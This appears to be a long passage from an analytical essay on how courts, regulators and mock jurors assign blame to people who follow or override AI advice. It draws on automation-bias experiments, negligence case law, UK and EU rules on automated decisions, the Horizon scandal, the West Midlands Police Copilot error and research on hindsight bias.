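Some of the highest figures for people following wrong AI advice come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers made up the AI's ratings, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

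Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a real system that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. The 46 physicians answered each question alone, then saw the system's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 of the 736 decisions, however, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong, and in 17 of those the physician gave up the right answer.

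When physicians thought that a cited source supported the system's wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so some physicians may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. A physician who reads the source and thinks it backs the AI has done more to check the answer than the lawyers who never looked up their citations, but can still be wrong.

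Similar behaviour can produce much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, and wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, though it seemed to make the errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. Chanda's physicians gave up a right answer in 35% of the cases where they could have, but in only about 2% of all decisions. An adjudicator who hears only one of these percentages could easily misjudge how unusual the operator's mistake was.

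Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those with unaltered recommendations.

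Design may do more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 physicians in a similar set-up with a newer model. Half also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers calculated from three other AI models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An employer decides how much effort a correction takes, and that bears on how much the operator should be blamed.

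People who use a flawed tool don't always notice its flaws. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment. Most of the physicians kept believing it even though those patients recovered no differently from the others.

Operators also reject good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that examiners disregarded a correct suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six correct ones.

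Telling operators to "be more sceptical" of AI can make their decisions worse. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and more than two thirds of those overrides replaced a correct answer. They rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they were only slightly able to tell the two apart. Richer displays changed how often they followed the AI but did not help them recognise its errors.

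### Blame for ignoring the tool and blame for obeying it

An operator who cannot reliably tell good advice from bad will sometimes follow bad advice or override good advice, and may be blamed for either. Mock jurors have usually been harder on operators who override. In *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo and Pezzo, 2006), students found less fault with a doctor who made an error after following a computer aid than with one who had no aid. They faulted a doctor who overrode the aid about as much as one who had none.

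*The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2008) sent a DVD of a mock malpractice trial over a possible appendicitis to a national sample of adults eligible for jury service. Using the aid made no difference to whether the jurors found that the physician had met the standard of care. But jurors who found against him wanted a harsher punishment if he had overridden the aid than if he had followed it. An earlier conference version (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006) reported that overriding an aid that pointed to appendicitis also made an adverse verdict more likely, so the evidence on punishment is firmer than the evidence on verdicts.

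Operators can also be blamed for following an AI. The lawyers who filed invented citations had followed one, and Avery's participants put more of the blame on the judge who followed an AI's bail figure than on the AI. The citations were easy to check and the bail figure was eight times the usual amount, whereas the physicians in the medical experiments had no obvious sign that the advice was wrong. Perhaps people blame operators for following visible errors and for overriding advice that only later turned out to be right, but none of these experiments tested that directly.

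If so, an operator who fears a lawsuit will tend to obey the AI whenever an error would be hard to see. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports on a 2026 experiment in which a second reading of the scan reduced blame, and quotes a complaint about biases "incentivizing radiologists not to disagree with AI". In the invented hospital, a radiologist who never dismissed a flag would send 900 patients without a bleed for further tests. Those patients would bear the cost and the worry, and no adjudicator would hear about it.

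Physicians interviewed for *It's still 100% on me* (2026) worried about how a court would regard an AI's recommendation in a malpractice case. They were more comfortable using the tool if they could discuss its output with a colleague and record what they had agreed. A second opinion is a sensible safeguard, because it gives the operator a reason to disagree with the AI that doesn't rest on her judgement alone.

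### When not using an AI becomes a fault

Mock jurors don't seem to think less of an operator for not consulting the system at all. In *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid* (Pezzo, Nash and colleagues, 2021), participants did not rate a physician lower for leaving an available aid unused, even when they knew it was more accurate than the physician. They rated a physician who didn't use the aid because he distrusted it lower than one who thought he already knew what it would show. They gave low ratings to a physician who consulted the aid and then ignored it. An operator worried only about blame would therefore do better not to consult the aid, which is a bad incentive if the aid is useful.

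Courts may be less forgiving, because they can decide that a whole profession's usual practice is not careful enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most of the trade did without them. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although the profession didn't routinely test people her age. English judges have a similar power under *Bolitho*. In *Marriott v West Midlands* (1999), a family doctor did not send a man with a head injury back to hospital, and the court found that decision indefensible because a small risk of disaster outweighed the trouble of a referral.

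An AI's better average accuracy may not be enough to give doctors a duty to use or rely on it. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that the test under English law is what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on. An average can also hide worse results for minority groups. Berz thinks the duty arises only if an institution has validated and endorsed the AI and the doctor has enough information about both the tool and its individual outputs. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau had predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require the use of a machine that was demonstrably better at diagnosis than doctors.

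Berz's first condition is sensible, since a radiologist can't validate software on her own or use a product her hospital hasn't bought. The second may be too strict, since a known error rate can be enough reason to order another test. A duty to check what the tool shows could therefore arise well before a duty to accept its answer.

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predicted that doctors would have to defer to machines. They feared that doctors would then lose their skills, and that nobody could step in if the machines became less accurate. Price, Gerke and Cohen think this unlikely for now, because the respectable-minority doctrine lets doctors keep using older methods.

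Professionals haven't agreed that there is a duty to use AI. According to Medical Economics (2025), 18 American and European surgeons in focus groups didn't regard AI as part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become so. The economist Anton Korinek said in Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation* that a breach would first require a consensus that using AI is best practice. In May 2026 the law professor Sara Gerke, who led the study of surgeons, warned in Physicians Practice (2026) that the standard of care may be moving faster than most physicians realise.

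### What mock-juror studies cannot show

Most of the evidence about blame in this area comes from mock-juror studies, in which members of the public judge an invented case. Researchers can change one fact and keep everything else the same, which no real court can do. But participants usually read only about a page, and they know that nobody will pay damages.

The percentages are therefore a poor forecast of verdicts. More than half of Bernstein's participants sided with the patient even when the story contained no AI, whereas American doctors win most of the malpractice cases that go to trial. The differences between versions of the story are more informative than the percentages themselves. Even these differences may not apply to every juror, because Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of the people who finished their survey, mostly for failing to understand the story, and courts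 don't screen jurors this way. However, their results were similar with those people included.

Alexander Stremitzer, one of Tobia's co-authors, told Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that liability also depends on expert testimony and on how the jurors interact. At a trial, one radiologist might testify that the spot looked like an old scar, and another that a trainee would have caught it. Such testimony could strengthen the effect of an AI's flag or remove it. If the two sides argued over the false discovery rate, jurors might give it less weight than Bernstein's participants, who read it as fact.

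A judge's instructions on the law may influence jurors less than lawyers hope. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 Americans divided the fault for harm involving an AI system. Some then learned of a legal rule under which a small change in those percentages could sharply change the compensation. Learning of the rule rarely changed how they divided the fault. When it did, they tended to justify the change with a new argument or factual assumption unrelated to the rule. An instruction about the standard of care might work differently, because it concerns what jurors are supposed to decide.

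Deliberation could make juries harsher, as Avery warned, and could also widen the gaps between versions of a story. In a random draw of twelve of Bernstein's brain-bleed participants who read the version without AI, at least seven would side with the patient about 56% of the time. For participants whose version included the AI's flag, the figure would be about 92%. Juries often reach the verdict most of their members favored at the start, so a 17-point difference in individual judgments could become a much larger difference between juries. A persuasive juror who understood error rates might also pull the group the other way. *Diverging Decisions?* used a design that could test this, in which mock jurors record a verdict alone, deliberate for up to 30 minutes and then try to agree on one.

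Few malpractice claims reach a jury, since judges dismiss some and the parties settle many more. Tobia and colleagues point out that jurors' likely reactions still matter, because both sides bargain with a possible verdict in mind. If a hospital's insurer expects jurors to punish a radiologist for dismissing an AI's flag, it may pay to settle her case even if an expert would have called her reading reasonable.

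## What shows that the operator really reviewed the decision

An adjudicator has to infer how carefully a radiologist read a scan from the available evidence: the order in which she worked, the time she took, the reasons she wrote down, the software's logs and the account she gave after the patient complained. This evidence matters more when a person works with an AI system, because an operator who thinks hard and then agrees with the system produces the same result as one who clicks "accept" without looking.

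### Reading the scan before and after the AI

The team that measured the AI penalty in 2025 has since tested whether the order of the radiologist's steps affects the verdict. In the study, published in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026, 282 mock jurors read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and makes bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

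In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, half of the participants read that a radiologist looked at a scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. The other half read that the radiologist interpreted it first without the AI and then again with it, and missed the bleed both times. With one reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. With two readings, 74 of 140 did (52.9%).

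Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the first group as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient, but the counts give about 41%. With groups of this size, the true gap could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percentage points. With double reading, the share siding with the patient is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the team's 2025 experiment, although comparisons between separate experiments are rough.

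The second group learned both that the radiologist had looked twice and that the first look was independent of the AI. The researchers acknowledge that the first reading alone might explain the result. A third group, reading about a radiologist who looked twice after seeing the flag, would have helped separate the two effects. The researchers also did not study the participants' reasons. Some may have given credit for effort, and others may have thought the bleed was hard to see.

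### Care and the appearance of care

Whether the participants were right to be lenient depends partly on whether double reading prevents mistakes. It should help against automation bias, because someone who has already formed an opinion can compare it with the AI's answer. But the radiologist in the *Nature Health* story made the opposite mistake by overriding a correct flag. She had already decided there was no bleed, so she may have looked the second time mainly to confirm that. The participants may have given her credit for a procedure that does little to prevent the kind of error she made.

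Mock jurors cannot show which workflow makes radiologists more accurate. One of the researchers told AJMC (2026), a journal on managed health care, that the best test is to have radiologists read the same cases under different workflows and compare their accuracy.

A trace of care is also useful evidence only while careless people tend not to leave it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of a hospital group's 100 radiologists are careful. 45 of the careful ones and 15 of the careless ones choose to write down an opinion before opening the AI's result. A radiologist who has recorded a first opinion then has a 75% chance of being careful (45 of 60). Now suppose the group's lawyers learn of this pattern and have the software require a first opinion on every scan. The careless radiologists type "normal" and move on. All 100 now have the record, so it no longer helps an adjudicator tell who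 is careful. The rule might still make some of them more careful, but the record would not identify which.

Other records are harder to produce without reviewing the case. If the radiologist wrote that the spot had not changed since an earlier scan, and the log shows that she opened that scan before signing, the two records support each other. A note such as "Reviewed, agree with AI" is weaker evidence because she could have written it about any scan.

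The time spent on a decision is most informative when it is too short for a real review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm had already picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the report, but nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. Longer times are harder to interpret, because an experienced radiologist may need less time than a trainee, and a log may include minutes she spent on the telephone with the scan open.

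### When a human signature counts as a human decision

Data protection law has had to define genuine review because some rules apply only when a machine decides alone. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation can make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

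European regulators do not accept token reviews, because an organisation could otherwise avoid the article by having someone approve decisions without considering them. Their guidance, as the Information Commissioner's Office (Britain's data protection regulator) quotes it, requires the reviewer to have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

The EU Court of Justice went further in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The EU court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no one to ask for an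 explanation, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

A high rate of agreement is by itself weak evidence that a reviewer failed to check the decisions, because a reviewer should usually agree with a system that is usually right. It is stronger evidence when the system is known to make mistakes. If a program is wrong in one case in ten and a reviewer has approved 1,000 of its decisions in a row, about 100 of those approvals were errors.

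Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament added the same definition to the rules for police data, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), and it took full effect on 5 February 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, the ICO says the law used to prohibit solely automated decisions, with exceptions, and now gives people a right to challenge them, with safeguards. Organisations therefore have more freedom to let machines decide alone, although the limits on using sensitive data, such as health records, remain tighter.

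The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from 31 March, lists what meaningful involvement requires (ADM is automated decision-making). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the result;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
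- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria apply to every decision, so checking an occasional sample isn't enough. The review must come before the organisation acts on the decision, and designing the system doesn't count as review. The organisation should also keep a record of what the person did. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

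All but the first and last of these criteria concern the reviewer's position, which the employer controls. If a hospital never explained its software's weak points, its radiologist would fail the fourth criterion however hard she worked. The list is less useful for judging whether a well-placed reviewer actually thought about a case, because it sets no minimum review time and no requirements for what the record contains. The human resources manager could formally satisfy it by glancing at the attendance data.

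Many organisations do not meet even the formal standard. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO talked to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence of inconsistent practice.

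These rules bind organisations and do not settle whether an individual operator was negligent, but they can help her in a negligence claim. If her employer gave her no authority to change the result, her signature shows very little about whether she took care. The employer has broken the law if it called such a decision human to avoid the safeguards.

### Risk scores and a judge's reasons

Courts have had to apply a similar test to judges. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. The judge's presentencing report included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending, and the scores rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned this in court and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, partly because the company kept its method secret and he could not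 challenge the scores.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and held that judges may consider a software-generated risk score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report containing the score must carry written warnings, including that the scores rest on group data and that some studies had questioned whether the software rated minority offenders unfairly.

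Requiring judges to give independent reasons produces a record that an appeal court can read, but the score may have influenced those reasons. The judge in Loomis's case later said that he had used the scores to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them. Nobody can check that claim, and the judge himself may not know whether it is true. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would at least show whether they had understood it.

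Judges would give much better evidence of review if they wrote down their reasons before seeing a risk score, as Htin proposes. If the sentence changed after the judge saw the score, everyone could see by how much. The radiologist's first reading in the *Nature Health* study works the same way.

### When the machine's record contradicts the person

Courts can also convict a truthful person because of a faulty record. The Post Office's Horizon system was ordinary accounting software, not AI, but its history is relevant whenever a log conflicts with an operator's account.

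Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, left evidence that he had been careful. When Horizon showed shortfalls he could not explain, he rang the Post Office's helpline dozens of times. Despite the calls, a High Court judge accepted Horizon's figures in 2007, found that he owed about £26,000 and ordered him to pay costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him. In a criminal trial in 2010, Seema Misra blamed Horizon for a £74,000 shortfall at her branch in Surrey, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for records of its errors. The jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

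English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to prove that the computer was operating properly. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded in 1997 that it served no useful purpose, and the courts returned to the older presumption. A defendant can in principle put the burden back on the prosecution by raising real doubt about the computer, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the evidence of Horizon's faults, and a sub-postmaster could see only the total on the screen.

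In a civil case brought by more than 500 sub-postmasters, a High Court judge found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. It criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems, and found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by insisting that the system was reliable. An Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions in May 2024.

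The presumption remained in force after the scandal. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on whether to change it in criminal cases. The ministry proposed to exclude routine material, such as text messages and photographs, from any change because having to prove that every phone worked would slow ordinary prosecutions.

Records are often accurate and can give good reason to doubt an operator's account, as the tablet data did in the Tempe crash. An adjudicator still needs to know who controls the record and whether the operator's side has had a chance to test it. If a hospital's log shows that a radiologist viewed a scan for four seconds, her lawyers should be able to find out whether the timer restarts when she switches screens.

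AI systems raise a further difficulty because they make mistakes even when nothing has malfunctioned. A program that misses one bleed in every hundred scans it clears may be performing as its makers intended. Even if a court correctly presumes that the program was working properly, that does not prove its answer on a particular scan was right.

### The football match that never took place

On 16 October 2025 Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises the city council on crowd safety, decided that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa. It acted on the advice of West Midlands Police. Eight days later the force gave the group a written report supporting the ban. In it, the force wrote that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham in November 2023, but there was no such match.

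In a letter to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, the chief constable, Craig Guildford (2026), explained how the error spread. On 5 September an intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to research Maccabi's last match in the UK, and the result was emailed to the operation's tactical commander the same day. The commander noted it in his plan, the manager repeated it at a senior meeting on 17 September, and it was included in the report dated 23 October. Nobody caught the error in those seven weeks, though a list of fixtures would have exposed it. By then the risk of invented facts was as well known as it was to the lawyers in *Ayinde*, and checking was just as easy.

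In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, gave the Home Secretary his preliminary findings on 14 January, after reviewing about 200 documents and interviewing 20 people. The force had not properly validated what it relied on, because some of the material in its report had not gone through its intelligence unit, and the unit's commander had no part in preparing the report.

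The invented match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed. Most of the others exaggerated the behaviour of Maccabi supporters at a match in Amsterdam in 2024. The report stated, for example, that they had thrown members of the public into a river, whereas Dutch police said one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, had influenced the force's advice.

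Missing records made the force's position worse. An officer met Dutch commanders by video on 1 October, turned his handwritten notes into an email and then threw the notes away. Guildford's letter dates the email to 9 October. Cooke could not establish what the Dutch officers had said.

The timing also limits how much the AI error can explain. The invented match appeared in the report of 24 October, after the group had made its decision, although the group's chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration" of the ban at that day's meeting. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) complicates this by reporting evidence that some of the claims about Amsterdam also came from an AI search. Some of that material was in a letter the force sent the group on 10 October, before the decision. The committee criticised the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence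 that it had to ask for more justification afterwards. Reasons that an organisation writes after its decision are poor evidence of how it decided.

Four bodies or officials have judged or are judging the conduct involved.

| Who judged | Whom | What they held |
|---|---|---|
| Chief inspector of constabulary, 14 January 2026 | The force | Unvalidated material, confirmation bias and poor records; no sign of antisemitism or malign intent |
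| Home Secretary, 14 January 2026 | The chief constable | Ultimate responsibility for a "failure of leadership" |
| Home Affairs Committee, 22 February 2026 | The force and the chief constable | No "basic due diligence"; a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" |
| Police watchdog, from 19 January 2026 | The chief constable, three other officers and a staff member | Allegations only; the investigation continued in August |

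Cooke stressed that he was inspecting the force's effectiveness, not investigating individual officers. He described the force's explanation of the ban to its officers and the public as careless, not deliberately distorted. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the House of Commons the same day that Guildford should have ensured more thorough work on such an important match, and that he no longer had her confidence. He had not run the search, so she was judging him on the duties of his role. She had no power to dismiss him. He retired two days later, and the local police and crime commissioner, who did have that power, said that he had "acted with honour", according to The Independent's *Ex-West Midlands Police chief could still face conduct probe despite retirement*.

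Guildford's own evidence did him as much harm as the original mistake. On 1 December he told the committee that the invented match came from "social media scraping", and on 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and that a Google search was to blame. He learned of the Copilot search on 9 January and wrote to correct the record on 12 January. The committee accepted that he had not intended to mislead it. However, others in the force knew about the AI by 6 January, and he had had five weeks since the first question to find out. The committee treated the repeated wrong answers as further evidence that the force did not check its information, whereas in the fake-citation cases candour mainly affected the penalty.

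In August the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it had found indications of possible gross misconduct by the staff member who ran the search, a senior officer and Guildford. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The senior officer may have failed to ensure that the report was accurate, and Guildford may have failed to ensure due diligence over it. The IOPC is also investigating two more officers for possible misconduct. The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* reports that the IOPC's director general said in January that the people preparing the report had to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure it was accurate. An honest mistake could meet that test if someone had tried to check the information.

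The committee understood that nobody had authorised the use of Copilot. How much that counts against the staff member should depend on what the force had told its employees. In October the IOPC warned police chiefs that officers who use AI in good faith could commit misconduct without knowing it if their force's policy is unclear. At the time, the IOPC was running two investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that a senior Derbyshire officer is under investigation over the use of Copilot in criminal cases.

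The inspectorate's final report, in September, called for robust quality checks on intelligence that officers prepare with AI. It also recommended that guidance tell members of safety advisory groups to declare their use of AI and have a person verify its output, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). A declaration would have helped the tactical commander, who received the invented match as a colleague's research, and would have made it harder for him to claim later that he had no reason to check.

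## How knowing the outcome changes the judgement

Adjudicators know how a decision turned out, which the operator did not know when making it. That knowledge can distort their judgement through hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable once one knows that it happened. It can also produce outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision as worse when it ends badly.

A juror with hindsight bias looks at the spot on the hypothetical radiologist's scan and thinks anyone could have told it was cancer. A juror with outcome bias can get the odds right, accepting that 19 in 20 such spots are scars, and still think less of her than of a colleague who dismissed an identical spot that turned out to be a scar. Hindsight bias is the more direct threat in a negligence claim, because the claim depends on what a careful person would have foreseen.

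### Experiments with and without the ending

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as a classic paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In one experiment, students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of four endings had been. One group read only the background. Each of the other four groups also read that a different ending had occurred.

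| Ending | Average estimate, no ending given | Average estimate by the group told of this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each group told an ending rated it more probable than the group told no ending did, although at most one of the four endings was true. Fischhoff then asked people who had been told an ending to answer as if they had not, and asked others to guess what people who had not been told would have said. Both groups overestimated how much they or others would have foreseen. Jurors face a similar task when a judge tells them to put themselves in the defendant's place.

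Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one success, with 890 participants in 2021, and two failures, one of them in 2025. The wider literature is more consistent. A 1991 meta-analysis of 122 studies found a small average effect, and a 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more foreseeable than about 65% of people who don't.

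The classic work on outcome bias is Baron and Hershey (1988), *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. In one of its stories, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would lengthen his life if it succeeded, but it killed 8% of patients. Participants knew everything the physician had known, yet they rated the decision higher if the operation succeeded. When asked, they said outcomes should not affect such ratings. The first of the five studies had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 and found the bias again.

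*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested how hindsight affects judgements of negligence. Participants considered whether a city should pay staff to watch a drawbridge through the winter in case of a flood. One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing before the winter. Others heard the same expert testimony at a trial after a flood had damaged someone's property. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of the first group thought the city should hire the staff, and 56.9% of those at the trial thought it should have. Sympathy for the flooded owner may explain some of that gap, because the trial added a victim as well as an outcome.

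Knowing the outcome affects professionals' judgement too. In a 1991 study, 112 anaesthetists reviewed 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. When the researchers changed only the injury, from temporary to permanent, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. In a lung-screening programme at the Mayo Clinic, doctors who knew where a tumour had appeared could find about nine in ten of the cancers in the outer lung on earlier films that colleagues had passed as clear.

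Hindsight bias is harder to prove in a real trial. In 2012, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison after an earthquake killed about 300 people in L'Aquila. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016), a review of hindsight research, attributes the court's decision to this bias. An appeal court later cleared the scientists. But the prosecution had accused them of falsely reassuring the public, and a court could condemn that without believing that anyone can predict earthquakes.

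### When the outcome is real evidence

An adjudicator who learns of a bad outcome should sometimes judge the operator more harshly. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that an outcome can be evidence of how good a decision was, and that courts handle such evidence inconsistently.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 radiologists are careless and miss 40% of visible tumours, while the other 900 miss 10%. If each reads one scan with a visible tumour, the careless ones miss 40 and the careful ones miss 90. A radiologist who missed a tumour therefore has a 31% chance of being careless (40 of 130), up from 10% before anyone knew of the miss. The miss is evidence against her, but by itself it does not meet the civil standard of more likely than not. If a juror concludes from the miss alone that she was probably careless, the bias is the difference between 31% and the juror's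 estimate.

### Warnings on file

Fischhoff's interest in hindsight bias came partly from Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor. As Fischhoff recalls in *Hindsight bias*, the book described how people blamed the American naval commander for missing signals that were "buried in noise" before the attack. AI systems produce and store many such signals. A lawyer can retrieve the one that mattered, with its time and score, without presenting the thousands of others.

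A hypothetical hospital ward uses software that warns nurses when a patient may be about to have a cardiac arrest. In a year, the ward treats 2,000 patients, 40 of whom have an arrest. The software raises 5,000 alerts, nearly 14 a day, and 1,500 patients get at least one.

| | Had an arrest | Had no arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one alert | 36 | 1,464 | 1,500 |
| No alert | 4 | 496 | 500 |

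If a court looks only at the 40 cardiac arrests, it sees that the software gave an alert before 36 of them, which makes those 36 look foreseeable. But three quarters of all patients had an alert, so giving alerts to the same number of patients at random would have caught about 30 of the arrests. The relevant figure for the nurse was the risk of arrest among patients with alerts, which was 2.4% (36 of 1,500). That is three times the risk for a patient without an alert and a good reason to check on the patient. If each alert takes ten minutes to answer, the nurses spend more than two hours a day on them, so a delay of 20 minutes on one busy night may be reasonable. The same delay would be hard to defend if the ward had only 50 alerts a year and 36 of them came before an arrest.

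A score can also mislead in hindsight. If the software gave a patient a 30% chance of cardiac arrest and the arrest happened, the score looks like a prediction that it would, although seven in ten patients with that score would not have had one. Logs can also protect an operator, because a stored score of 1% shows that the estimated risk was low. Trials rarely have an estimate like this, which nobody revised after learning the outcome.

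Overriding an AI creates a further problem because the record shows the option the person rejected. In Baron and Hershey's studies of gambles, participants thought less of a choice when the rejected option would have turned out well. A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag has made such a choice, which may partly explain why the mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who missed what the AI flagged. Bernstein, Tobia and Avery's results cannot show whether it does, because all their stories about AI ended in harm. Testing this would require an experiment in which half the participants read about the same dismissed flag with a harmless ending.

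### The commander's information

The law of war has an explicit rule against hindsight. In late 1944 Lothar Rendulic, a German general retreating through northern Norway, had his troops destroy homes across the region because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him, but they never did. A US military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes in 1948 but acquitted him of the destruction. It asked whether, in the conditions of the time, he had "acted within the limits of honest judgment", even if that judgement was wrong.

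Later versions of the Rendulic rule require more than an honest judgement. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on protecting civilians, it declared that commanders must base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time. In the *Galić* case (2003), the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. The rule therefore gives little protection to a commander who never asked an obvious question.

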